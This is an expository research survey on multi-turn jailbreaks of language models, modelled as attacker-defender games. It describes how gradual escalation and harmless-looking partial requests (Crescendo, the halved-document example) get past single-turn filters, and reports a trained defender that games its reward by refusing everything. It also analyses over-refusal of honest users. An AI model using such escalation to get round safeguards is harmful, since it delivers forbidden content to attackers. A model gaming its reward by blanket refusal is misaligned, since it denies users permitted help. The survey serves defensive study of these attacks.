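# Multi-turn jailbreaks as sequential games: should a defence judge single turns or whole conversations?

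## What a multi-turn jailbreak is and how a game describes it

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help hurting people, and often add filters that check users' messages and the model's replies. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the forbidden content anyway. Some jailbreaks fit into a single message, but a multi-turn jailbreak takes several messages in one conversation, and the user chooses each message after reading the last reply. Researchers treat this as a contest between an attacker, who is the user with the forbidden goal, and a defender, which is the model and any filters around it. A turn is one user message and the reply to it, and the history is everything both sides have said so far.

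The subject is young, but in their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) counted 45 distinct multi-turn jailbreak methods by August 2026. They excluded single prompts that contain an invented dialogue, because in these the attacker never reacts to a real reply.

### Why a later turn can succeed where the first would fail

A chat model computes every reply from the whole history. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, write this as

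$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $H_{t-1}$ is the history before it, and $r_t$ is the reply of the model $\mathcal{M}$. The same message can therefore draw one reply at turn one and a different reply at turn six.

A useful assistant has to work out from earlier turns what the user wants, because a request like "Expand on the second point" means nothing by itself. An attacker exploits this ability. The attacker need not state the forbidden goal in any one message, and by the time it becomes plain, the history may already contain material that makes the last step look small. Training may not have prepared the model for such a history, because developers often do their refusal training on short, single-turn conversations, as Li, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*.

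Sending the same request many times in fresh conversations differs from a multi-turn jailbreak because each attempt starts from an empty history. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, which can get large without any skill on the attacker's part. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that 392 attempts at $p = 0.01$ give 98%. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success, while an earlier evaluation had reported 31% for single tries.

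The survey by Li and colleagues includes a small experiment on whether a conversation helps an attacker more than persistence alone. They put the same forbidden requests to four models in three ways: once, directly; repeatedly, with small rewordings after each refusal, up to a fixed number of tries; and at the end of a conversation that began on safe, related topics and approached the request gradually. On GPT-4o the three success rates were 12%, 18% and 71%. On Llama 3.3 70B they were 5%, 9% and 44%, and the other two models showed the same order. Gradual build-up helped far more than repetition. The experiment covers only one build-up method and far fewer retries than a patient attacker could make, so it supports only the survey's modest claim that the way a conversation is organised seems to contribute something beyond its length.

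### The first results, from 2024

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known multi-turn jailbreak, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attack starts with harmless questions and escalates by building on the model's own replies. They reported high success rates against every chat system they tried, including the GPT-4, Gemini and Claude models of the time.

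The most quoted result came later that year, from a human red-teaming study by Li and colleagues. Experienced testers tried to break four defences using 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. All four defences were applied to the same small open model, Llama 3 8B. Up to three testers worked on each request, each for at most 30 minutes. For comparison, the team collected results for six automated single-turn attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded.

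| Defence | Humans, several turns | Automated attacks, one turn |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0.0% (figures from the paper that introduced the defence) |

According to the abstract, human attackers had a success rate above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated attack. That is true of LAT, where the best single automated attack reached 5.8%, and of Cygnet. It is not true of RR, where humans succeeded just over half the time, or of DERTA, which automated attacks had already broken. The team took Cygnet's automated scores from another paper, whose tests may have given the model different standing instructions, and they advise against comparing those scores directly with the human ones.

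A bigger problem is that the table compares humans who had several turns with programs that had one, so it cannot separate the effect of extra turns from the effect of using human attackers. No group of testers was limited to one message. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn, but the testers may not have needed the extra turns.

In a later paper, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), the attacker was a model instead of a human. It ran Crescendo automatically against a model with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when harmful output is forming. An automatic scorer marked 54.2% of these attacks as successful, while an earlier test of various single-turn attacks new to the defence had found an average success rate of 3.8%. Human ingenuity cannot explain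 that gap, but part of it may come from the scoring, because the researchers found that their scorer did not always follow their own definition of success.

Both 2024 results concern models that their makers have long since replaced, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems. The results still raise the question of whether a defence that looks nearly perfect against single messages also works across whole conversations.

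### A conversation as a tree

Game theory usually represents a contest in which players take turns as a tree, called an extensive-form game. Each branching point is one player's turn, each branch is a move, and exactly one history of moves leads to each point. The tips of the tree are the final outcomes, and each has a payoff for each player, a number measuring how good that outcome is for them.

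A two-turn example shows how it works. Suppose a document does no harm in halves but can do harm whole, and suppose for now that the defender knows the user to be an attacker. The attacker may ask for the first half or leave. If asked, the defender hands it over or refuses, and a refusal ends the conversation. If the attacker gets the first half, the same two steps follow for the second. The attacker gains 10 points for the whole document and loses 1 for each message sent. The defender gains 1 for each answer, since answering is what the system is for, and loses 10 if the whole document gets out. (The numbers are invented, but any with the same ordering would do.)

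| Course of the conversation | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker leaves at once | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for the first half, defender refuses | −1 | 0 |
| Gets the first half, then leaves | −1 | 1 |
| Gets the first half, asks for the second, defender refuses | −2 | 1 |
| Gets both halves | 8 | −8 |

One solves such a tree by backward induction, which starts at the last choice and works back to the first. At the last choice, the defender gets 1 for refusing and −8 for answering, so it refuses. One step earlier, the attacker foresees this refusal and leaves, because leaving gives −1 and asking again gives −2. At its first choice, the defender therefore gets 1 for handing over the first half and 0 for refusing, so it hands it over. At the start, the attacker would get −1 for asking and 0 for not asking, so the attacker never asks.

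The solution is a pair of complete plans, one for each player. The defender's plan includes a refusal at a point that play never reaches, and that refusal deters the attacker. Strategies are called subgame-perfect if they remain best choices from every point of the tree, including those that play never reaches. A plan that threatened to refuse the first half as well would not be subgame-perfect, because refusing there loses the defender a point and gains nothing.

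If the defender follows a fixed rule of answering anything that looks harmless by itself, the attacker's best response (the strategy that does best against that rule) is to ask twice, for a payoff of 8. Because the defender's rule is fixed, the attacker is the only player left, and its problem becomes a Markov decision process, in which one decision-maker acts step by step in an environment that responds with fixed probabilities.

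### What the defender does not know

The backward calculation assumed perfect information, meaning that each player knows everything that happened before their move. A chat does not meet this condition because, although both sides can read the transcript, the defender does not know why the user is asking. An auditor may have good reasons for wanting both halves of the document and may write exactly the same two messages as the attacker.

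Game theorists model the defender's uncertainty about the user by adding a chance move at the start of the game tree. This move determines whether the user is an attacker or an auditor, and only the user sees the result. The defender's last decision then appears at two points in the tree, one for each kind of user, and the defender cannot tell which one it has reached.

Let $b$ be the share of attackers among the users who ask for the second half, and let the defender earn 1 for each answer to an auditor, with no loss if an auditor gets the whole document. Answering the second request is then worth $2(1-b) - 8b = 2 - 10b$ on average, and refusing is worth 1, so the defender should answer if fewer than one in ten of these users are attackers. Reading the transcript more closely does not help if both kinds of user write the same words. Backward induction is also no longer enough, because $b$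 depends on how many attackers choose to get this far, which depends on what the defender does. Refusing the auditors is over-refusal, the refusal or interruption of users whose requests are legitimate, and in this game the defender cannot stop the attackers without it.

### What a judge sees and what it decides on

In this literature, a judge is any check that rates messages, such as a classifier, a second language model or a person. A scoring judge decides after an experiment whether the attack succeeded. A defence needs a check that runs during the conversation, which the survey by Li and colleagues calls a monitor to distinguish the two.

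That survey sorts monitors by how much they can observe: one turn, one whole conversation, or several linked conversations. Because the harmful purpose often shows only across a whole conversation, it calls safety mechanisms confined to one turn "structurally insufficient". This claim is about what a judge sees and leaves open what the judge should decide on, though people often confuse the two. A judge could read the entire history and still rule only on the next reply.

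Taking the two questions separately gives four kinds of defence, and the halved document tells them apart.

A message-level judge sees one message or reply alone and rules on that. It lets both halves through.

An exchange-level judge also evaluates the current reply, but takes the earlier conversation into account. It allows the first half of the document, then blocks the second half because it would complete the document. If the user then asks for a soup recipe, the judge allows the recipe.

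A conversation-level judge assesses the whole conversation or carries a risk estimate from turn to turn. After the request for the second half, it might end the conversation and so cut off the recipe. That is a real loss if the user was the auditor. But of the four designs, only this one can act when no single reply is bad enough to block.

A look-ahead defence chooses the current reply by what that reply makes possible later. In the tree above, it would behave just like the exchange-level judge, because the refusal at the second turn is reliable. Real refusals sometimes fail, however. If the second one fails with probability $f$, then giving the first half to a known attacker who will go on asking has an expected payoff of $(1-f) - 8f = 1 - 9f$ for the defender. Once $f$ passes one in nine, refusing the first half is better, even though that half is harmless. The case for looking ahead therefore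 depends on how often the later checks fail and how well the defender can predict what the user will do next, neither of which is in the history.

### How researchers count success

The usual measure in all of this work is the attack success rate, the share of forbidden goals for which an attack obtains the content, as scored by a stated judge. For a conversation, the survey by Li and colleagues writes the test as

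$$\exists\, t \le N \ \text{ such that } \ s_t \ge \tau$$

The attack succeeds if the judge's score $s_t$ reaches the threshold $\tau$ at any turn $t$ within the budget of $N$ turns, so a longer budget can only help the attacker.

Despite its name, attack success rate counts goals and not attempts, as Chouldechova and colleagues stress, and researchers differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. In one study they examined, a team reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it had picked the most promising of 392 replies per request for its own method and drawn only one for the rival. The two numbers therefore measure different things. The 54.2% for automated Crescendo is also hard to compare with per-goal rates, because it is the share of attacks that succeeded, with 20 attacks run per goal.

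Judges make mistakes too, and the mistakes do not cancel out. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that are equally vulnerable, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On one system it reports 60% and on the other 46%. The first figure arises if the judge catches 90% of the successes and miscounts 30% of the failures, the second if it catches 76% and miscounts 16%. A reader would conclude that the second system was safer, and would be wrong.

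Conversations give judges more room to disagree. A judge may score the last reply or the whole history, and may answer yes or no or give a grade from one to five. Zhang and colleagues scored the same attack outputs with different judges and found that measured success changed substantially, because the judges disagreed about when partial progress counts as success. Changing the judge and the budget was enough to reorder the attacks they compared. In the human red-teaming study, GPT-4o as a judge tended to count partial answers to harmful requests as successes, but in multi-turn conversations it missed some successes that human reviewers had confirmed. The study counted a human red-teamer's attack as successful only when the reviewers and GPT-4o agreed, so its success figures for human red-teamers are low estimates.

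The list of goals can mislead as well. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten requests that one evaluation had filed as forbidden political activity and found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly fine, so a model that answered those two would wrongly look unsafe.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier work warning that small evaluations yield wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. With 240 requests, the margin of error on a rate near 70% is about six points either way, so the human study's rates of 75.4% against LAT and 70.4% against Cygnet do not establish which defence is weaker.

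## Two published game models of a conversation

The halved-document example gives a tree with five endings. In a real conversation every move is a whole message and the tree is too large to draw, so a game model of a jailbreak has to simplify something. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) dropped the tree in *Red Teaming Game*. They trained attacking and defending models against each other and recorded in a table how each attacker fared against each defender. Han and Zhu (2025) kept the tree in *A Dynamic Stackelberg Game Framework for Agentic AI Defense Against LLM Jailbreaking*, but used payoffs so simple that the solution is nearly trivial.

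### A game with another process inside it

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points before somebody else does. Ma and colleagues had one language model red-team another and described the contest on two levels.

On the lower level, a model writes a single message. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another. The team treats this as a Markov decision process, in which the state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the reward depends on the sentence that results. On the upper level, a move is a finished message, and attacker and defender alternate for a fixed number of rounds. That is an extensive-form game. With $\mathcal{T}$ for the token process and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dialogue game, the Red Teaming Game is the pair

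$$\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{D})$$

The split lets the upper level determine which messages are worth sending and leaves the lower level to reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to make a model more likely to write sentences that score well.

In the experiments, payoffs arrive after every round. A separate toxicity model, which the team trained on human preference data about safety, reads a question together with its answer and returns a score $s$ that is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. In round $t$, the attacker and the defender receive

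$$u^{\text{att}}_t = s(q_t, r_t) + d_t, \qquad u^{\text{def}}_t = -u^{\text{att}}_t$$

where $q_t$ is the attacker's message, $r_t$ is the reply, and $d_t$ is a bonus for variety, which discourages the attacker from repeating one message that works. The two payoffs always cancel, which makes the game zero-sum.

The toxicity model scores one question and its answer without the earlier turns, so it is close to a message-level judge. If an attacker obtained the halved document in this game, each half would count as safe, and the attacker would get no reward for having both. Each message's reward is the score of its own round, so a harmless message that prepares a later success gets no reward itself, although such preparation is what separates a multi-turn jailbreak from a series of single attempts.

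### From a tree to a matrix

Ma and colleagues aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game this is an attractive target for a defender, because a defender who plays the equilibrium strategy will average at least the equilibrium payoff against any attacker.

To measure how far a pair of strategies $\sigma$ is from equilibrium, the team uses exploitability, the sum of what each player could still gain by switching to a best response:

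$$\mathrm{Expl}(\sigma) = \sum_i \Big( \max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \sigma_{-i}) - U_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \Big)$$

Here $U_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the opponent's strategy. Suppose the attacker in the halved-document game asks for both halves and the defender answers everything. The attacker's payoff is 8, and it cannot do better. The defender's payoff is −8, and it could get 1 by refusing the second half. Exploitability is therefore 0 + 9 = 9, whereas at an equilibrium it is zero.

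Counterfactual regret minimisation, one of the best-known methods for solving large game trees directly, passes through the tree repeatedly and corrects the choice at each decision point. Ma and colleagues judge that it would take too much computation for dialogue. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and messages of 50 tokens, a single move has about $10^{235}$ options.

They replace the tree with a matrix of whole policies. Each policy is a complete language model, with a rule for what to write after any conversation history. The team builds on an existing family of algorithms called policy-space response oracles. The procedure works as follows.

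1. Start with one attacking model and one defending model.
2. Let every attacker play every defender over many conversations, and enter the average payoffs in a matrix.
3. Work out from the matrix how often each side should use each of its models. The result is a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities over models.
4. Train a new attacker against the defenders' mixture, and a new defender against the attackers' mixture.
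5. Add both to the matrix and return to step 2.

Step 4 supplies the best responses, each of which takes about 20,000 three-round conversations. The team also proves that the procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium if the diversity measure is concave and the trained responses approach true best responses as training goes on. Nobody can check the second condition for a language model, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the procedure.

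The same difficulty affects measurements of exploitability. Exploitability is defined by the best possible response, but the team can only use the best response that training finds. Training may miss a better attacker, so the measured value is a lower bound on the defender's exploitability.

Converting a game tree into a matrix loses other information, and the halved-document example is small enough to show this. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff, then the defender's.

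| Attacker's plan | Answer both halves | Answer the first, refuse the second | Refuse the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ask for the first half, then leave | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Ask for both, unless refused | 8, −8 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

Backward induction found one solution to this game, in which the attacker never asks and the defender would answer the first request and refuse the second. The matrix has that equilibrium too, but it also has one in which the defender would refuse the first request. If the attacker never asks, all the defender's plans earn 0, so the matrix gives no reason to prefer the sensible plan to the needlessly strict one. Subgame perfection rules out the strict plan, but a matrix of averages cannot, because it contains no information about requests that never come. Adding a few attackers who ask once and leave to the mixture would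 break the tie, but only at the points those attackers reach. This is one reason to want many different opponents.

The trained models still read the history, so a defender in this game can respond differently in round three than in round one. The matrix omits only the check that each response is a good one given the conversation up to that point.

### What the experiments found

Ma and colleagues used an attacker, a defender and a toxicity model with about three billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Conversations lasted three rounds, with at most 50 new tokens per message in training. The first message came from a fixed dataset of harmful questions, so the attacker wrote messages only in the second and third rounds.

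Over 15 iterations, measured exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. These figures are evidently in points of the toxicity score, since a gap between success rates could not reach 6. Average scores in match-ups between trained models ranged from about −10 to +10, so 0.8 is small, though undiscovered attackers might do better.

The opening questions from the dataset drew harmful replies 52% of the time at the start of training and 1% afterwards. In the later rounds, where the trained attacker wrote its own messages, the rate settled at about 10%. The gap between 1% and 10% cannot be attributed to the later turns alone, because the quality of the attacker changed along with the turn number. The opening questions came from a set the defender had trained on, while the later messages came from an opponent trained to beat it.

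A comparison with ordinary training better supports the game approach. The team trained one defender against a fixed attacker and one attacker against a fixed defender, then swapped opponents.

| Defender | Attacker | Average toxicity (above zero is harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against one fixed attacker | That fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| Trained against one fixed attacker | Trained in the game | +7.43 |
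| Fixed, untrained | Trained against that defender | +10.02 |
| Trained in the game | Trained against one fixed defender | −6.90 |

The defender that looked safe against its training partner did badly against an attacker from the game. A defence against which a known list of attacks very rarely succeeds may have the same weakness, which fits the human red-teaming results of 2024.

The team tested whether training on several rounds improved the results by training defenders on conversations of one to five rounds. Each defender trained on 60,000 rounds in total, so the one-round defender trained on 60,000 conversations and the five-round defender on 12,000. Defenders trained on three, four or five rounds reached better combinations of safety and helpfulness than those trained on one or two. The team thinks longer conversations gave the models more varied data and so did less damage to their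 general ability.

However, that comparison used single-turn tests, with harmful questions to measure safety and instructions to measure helpfulness. The result therefore concerns what makes good training material, but it doesn't show whether training on longer conversations helps a model resist longer attacks.

The attackers also worked against larger models of the time. Against OpenChat 3.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, a three-billion-parameter attacker from the twelfth iteration had success rates of 52% and 56% in the second and third rounds, up from 40% for the dataset's opening questions. Against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the rates were 8% and 13%, up from 1% in the first round. All these rates depend on the team's own toxicity model. The appendix shows that this model scored some political news headlines between 7 and 15, well into its harmful range, while Perspective API,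 a widely used detector of harmful text, did not flag them. An attacker trained on such a score can raise its success rate by learning what scores as harmful, whether or not anyone else would call it harmful.

### Han and Zhu's tree

Han and Zhu start from the tree and write the game as a tuple, a list of everything needed to define it:

$$\Gamma = (N, V, E, x_0, (V_t^i), A, H, Z_T, O_T, o_T, u_T)$$

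$N$ is the set of players, the attacker (1) and the defender (2). $V$ is the set of decision points, $E$ is the set of moves that connect them, and $x_0$ is the starting point, where the attacker makes the first query. $V_t^i$ is the set of points where player $i$ decides in round $t$. $A$ is the set of actions and $H$ the set of histories. After $T$ rounds, play ends at a point in $Z_T$. The function $o_T$ labels each complete history as safe interaction, jailbreak or blocked, the three labels in $O_T$, and $u_T$ turns the label into payoffs.

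In their example the attacker opens with one of three broad types of prompt. The defender can accept it, reject it or redirect, which means steering the conversation elsewhere without ending it.

The payoffs differ between versions of the paper. In the 2026 version, titled *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, a jailbreak gives the attacker +1 and the defender −1, and every other ending gives both 0. In the 2025 version, a blocked conversation also gave the defender +1 and the attacker −1, while a safe interaction gave both 0, so the defender did better by blocking someone than by having a normal conversation with them.

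This design improves on the Red Teaming Game by basing the label on the complete history. A document that leaks in two halves can therefore count as a jailbreak even though each reply would pass on its own. The payoff depends on the whole conversation and comes once, at the end.

For a solution, Han and Zhu turn to the Stackelberg game, a standard model in which a leader acts first and a follower sees the leader's action before responding. The defender leads. Let $v_{i,t}(h_t)$ be the payoff that player $i$ can expect from history $h_t$ if both play optimally from there. The attacker's best response to a defender action $a_{2,t}$ is

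$$\mathrm{BR}_{1,t}(a_{2,t}) = \arg\max_{a_{1,t}} v_{1,t}\big(h_{t-1} \cup \{a_{2,t}, a_{1,t}\}\big)$$

and the defender chooses with that response in mind:

$$v_{2,t-1}(h_{t-1}) = \max_{a_{2,t}} v_{2,t}\big(h_{t-1} \cup \{a_{2,t}, \mathrm{BR}_{1,t}(a_{2,t})\}\big)$$

Solving these two lines by backward induction gives an action for each player at every history. Han and Zhu call the resulting pair of strategies a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium.

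The definition assumes that the attacker always has exactly one best response. With payoffs of 0 and 1, this is rarely true, because an attacker who cannot win gets 0 from every message. The error is harmless when the game is zero-sum, because messages that are equally good for the attacker are also equally good for the defender. It would matter in a game where the defender's payoff depended on which of several messages, all equally good for the attacker, the attacker chose.

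### The redirect example, worked backwards

Redirection makes the game tree deeper than one exchange. In Han and Zhu's example, the game continues after a redirect, and the attacker adapts and may escalate. If the game is limited to one extra round and uses the 2026 payoffs, a forbidden request leads to these endings.

| Course of play | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Defender accepts at once | 1 | −1 |
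| Defender rejects at once | 0 | 0 |
| Defender redirects, attacker gives up | 0 | 0 |
| Defender redirects, attacker presses on, defender accepts | 1 | −1 |
| Defender redirects, attacker presses on, defender rejects | 0 | 0 |

At its last choice, the defender gets −1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, so it rejects. One step earlier, the attacker gets 0 whether it gives up or continues, so it is indifferent. At its first choice, the defender therefore gets −1 for accepting and 0 for either rejecting or redirecting.

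So redirecting is exactly as good as rejecting. If the later rejection can fail, even rarely, redirecting is worse because it gives the attacker another try. Under the 2025 payoffs, redirecting is worse even if the later rejection never fails. The attacker gives up after a redirect, because giving up yields 0 and continuing yields −1, and the defender gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by rejecting immediately.

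Whatever the history, a defender who can still reject can guarantee itself a payoff of 0, which is the most it can ever get under the 2026 payoffs. Rejecting every message from the first turn is therefore a best strategy for the defender in the whole game, for any number of rounds and any set of prompts.

### Local equilibrium and its three regimes

Han and Zhu say plainly that nobody can write out the full tree for a real model, so the 2026 version adds a condition that one can check around a single history. Let $v_1(h_t)$ be what the attacker can get from the current history, and let $\bar{v}_1(h_t)$ be what it can expect from trying messages close in meaning to the present one. The history is in a local $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if

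$$\bar{v}_1(h_t) \le \varepsilon$$

for some small number $\varepsilon$. In words, small changes to the message gain the attacker almost nothing on average.

They distinguish three regimes. In disequilibrium, $v_1 = 1$ and the attacker already has a jailbreak. In fragile safety, $v_1 = 0$ and the present message fails, but most of its neighbours are jailbreaks, so $\bar{v}_1$ is near 1. In robust local equilibrium, the neighbours fail too and $\bar{v}_1$ is near 0. They also built a defence agent based on this idea that simulates attacks and blocks messages close to known successful attacks.

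Fragile safety is a useful notion because a test that sends one message and records a refusal cannot distinguish it from robust safety. Calling the last regime an equilibrium overstates what the condition guarantees, though, because the condition covers only nearby messages, and an attacker in a real conversation can abandon an approach and try something distant. The size of $\varepsilon$ also has to be stated, since no payoff exceeds 1 and every history therefore satisfies the condition with $\varepsilon = 1$. Han and Zhu note that fragile histories satisfy it only as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1.

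The condition also concerns only the attacker. At every history, a model that rejects everything has $v_1 = 0$ and $\bar{v}_1 = 0$, so it is in robust local equilibrium, the best of the three regimes, even though it is useless.

### Free refusals

Both games have this fault, and in the Red Teaming Game it showed up during training. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues report that their defender kept earning higher rewards from a fixed pattern, a stock opening followed by a refusal. When they screened out replies that contained typical refusal phrases, the defender found other ways to refuse. They also describe a training term that rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text, which is meant to keep it able to follow instructions. That term discourages refusing everything, but it is not part of the game as defined, so the equilibrium of the training process they ran does not quite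 match the one in their theorem.

A zero-sum game cannot represent a conversation with an honest user, in which a helpful answer benefits both sides and a refusal leaves both worse off. In a zero-sum game, anything bad for the attacker is good for the defender, and there is no other player whom a refusal could harm.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026) drops the zero-sum assumption and trains an attacking and a defending model together. By its own measurements, the resulting defender is both more helpful and more resistant to attack. Neither of the two earlier games can express the aim of improving both.

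### Knowing the messages without knowing the purpose

Han and Zhu assume perfect information, which is reasonable in one respect, because the messages in a chat are visible. *Information Security Games* (2021), a survey, distinguishes perfect information, where the players know the state of the game, from complete information, where they know each other's objectives, options and payoffs. Poker has complete but imperfect information, since players know each other's objectives but can't see each other's hands. The survey's example of perfect but incomplete information is the board game Ticket to Ride. A chat is similar because the user's objective is hidden.

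Han and Zhu also assume complete information, because their game has a single attacker whom the defender cannot mistake for anyone else. *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, a separate paper from the same year (Zhu, 2025), models interactions between language models without assuming complete information or fully rational players.

The chance move from the halved-document game, which makes the user an attacker or an auditor, would repair this. But if attackers and auditors can send the same messages, subgame perfection would then require no more than an ordinary Nash equilibrium. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) defines a subgame as a part of the tree that begins at one point and never separates points that a player cannot tell apart. Each of the defender's decision points on the attacker's side would have an indistinguishable one on the auditor's side, and only the whole tree contains both.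 The whole game is therefore its only subgame, so the recursion in Han and Zhu's definition has no smaller subgame to start from.

The replacement is a solution in which the defender holds a belief about the user and acts well given that belief. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies a sequential game between an attacker and a defender in which only the defender lacks information. The attacker needs to track only the state of the game and the defender's current belief, which avoids an endless regress of each side guessing what the other believes. A chat has the same one-sided structure if the attacker knows how the defender forms its beliefs, which is a strong assumption about someone probing a commercial system from outside. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* (2026) also gives the attacker a hidden intent, and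 its equilibria show inherent advantages for the attacker.

### Adding honest users to the game

We can see the effect of each missing piece by making small changes to Han and Zhu's payoffs. The defender still gets −1 for a jailbreak and 0 for a rejection, and gets 0.2 for fully answering an honest user. The numbers are again invented. Let $b$ be the share of attackers among users who send a certain request, and suppose at first that the defender can only accept or reject it.

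| | Defender knows the user's purpose | Purpose hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Helping is worth nothing | Reject attackers; any reply to the others | Reject everyone |
| Helping is worth 0.2 | Reject attackers, help everyone else | Help if $b$ is below one in six |

The two changes produce a trade-off only when made together. If the defender values help and can see the user's purpose, it gives each user the right reply and loses nothing. If it cannot see the purpose but places no value on help, it rejects everyone and loses nothing it values. With both changes, accepting is worth $0.2(1-b) - b$, which is positive as long as $b < 1/6$.

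Redirecting can now be worthwhile too. Suppose a redirect offers a safe partial answer, worth 0.1 when the user is honest, and one attacker in twenty still gets the forbidden content by pressing on. The average value is then $0.2 - 1.2b$ for accepting, $0.1 - 0.15b$ for redirecting and 0 for rejecting.

| Share of attackers | Accept | Redirect | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **0.14** | 0.09 | 0 |
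| 30% | −0.16 | **0.06** | 0 |
| 80% | −0.76 | −0.02 | **0** |

The defender should accept when attackers make up less than about 9.5% of these users, redirect when they make up between that share and two thirds, and reject above that. Each reply is best for some mixture of users, which was not true in the original game. The thresholds depend on the numbers used, and nobody has published reliable estimates of those numbers for a real service. Still, unlike the original payoffs, these payoffs give a reason to redirect, because a redirect preserves some value for honest users at a small risk.

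### Who leads

The Stackelberg label also has a problem, because the user speaks first in a chat. Han and Zhu handle this by placing the opening query at the root of the tree, before round one, so that each round consists of the defender's reply and the attacker's next message. The defender acts first in every round only because of where they divide the rounds. If each round began with the user's message, the attacker would lead. Their choice also means that the game ends with an attacker's message that the defender never answers, although the outcome formally depends on that message.

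*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) defines games with perfect information in which the defender moves first. The attacker's strategy in these games is a function that gives a response to each possible defender action. If the attacker cannot tell the defender's actions apart at all, the payoffs are the same as in a game where both move at once, so moving first matters only if the attacker can see the defender's action.

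In a real service, the defender does lead in a different sense. A company fixes its model and filters before release, and attackers can then study their behaviour for weeks. The company has committed to a whole policy, and the attacker responds to it. Han and Zhu's defender gains nothing from this kind of commitment, because in a finite zero-sum game with perfect information each side can secure the same value whether it commits first or second.

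Commitment begins to matter when some users are honest and users' purposes are hidden. In the earlier choice between accepting and rejecting, assume that an attacker loses 0.1 per request and gains 1 from a jailbreak. The example also assumes enough would-be attackers that their share would exceed one in six if all of them asked.

Without commitment, no pure plan is stable. If the defender accepts, every attacker asks, and the defender should switch to rejecting. If it rejects, attackers stop asking, and accepting becomes safe again. In equilibrium, attackers are one sixth of those who ask, and the defender accepts one request in ten. An attacker's expected gain is $0.1 \times 1 - 0.1 = 0$. The defender's expected gain is also zero, the same as if it rejected everyone.

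A defender that can commit does a little better. It announces that it will accept slightly fewer than one in ten such requests and keeps to that rate. The attackers' average payoff from asking is then negative, so they stay away, and the defender gains almost 0.02 for each honest user who asks. Commitment removes the temptation to accept more requests once the attackers have gone, and so does a fixed policy, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

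The gain is small because each attempt reduces the attacker's payoff only slightly. If a request reduced it by 0.5, the defender could accept nearly half of all requests without attracting attackers, and help five times as many honest users.

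## The attacker as a reinforcement learner

Researchers who build automated attackers to test models usually treat the target model as fixed rather than as a second player, and describe the attack as a Markov decision process. In *There are Levels to It*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) believed they were the first to apply reinforcement learning to multi-turn red-teaming as a sequence of decisions. Ma and colleagues had already trained attackers on three-round conversations, though in a two-player game.

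### The objective

The state $h_t$ is the forbidden goal together with everything both sides have said before turn $t$. The attacker's action is its next message $q_t$. The target model, which never changes, writes a reply, and the message and reply join the history to form the next state. A judge scores the reply, and the score is the reward $R_t$. The conversation ends after at most $T$ turns. In this notation, the objective that Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, give the attacker is

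$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}R_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the attacker's policy, which gives a probability to every possible next message in every state. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the conversations that policy produces, which vary because goals differ and both models generate their words partly at random. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward two turns away counts 81% as much as an immediate one. Park and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$, so all turns count equally. The sum in the brackets is called the return.

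An attacker that maximises the return can prefer a conversation with no jailbreak to one that contains a jailbreak. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a jailbreak needs a score of at least 0.9. With $\gamma = 1$, a conversation that scores 0.5 three times has a return of 1.5, while one that scores 0, 0 and 1 has a return of 1. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) uses a similar model to audit systems for unwanted behaviour such as flattery or blackmail. It guides the search by discounted sums but reports the highest single score in each conversation.

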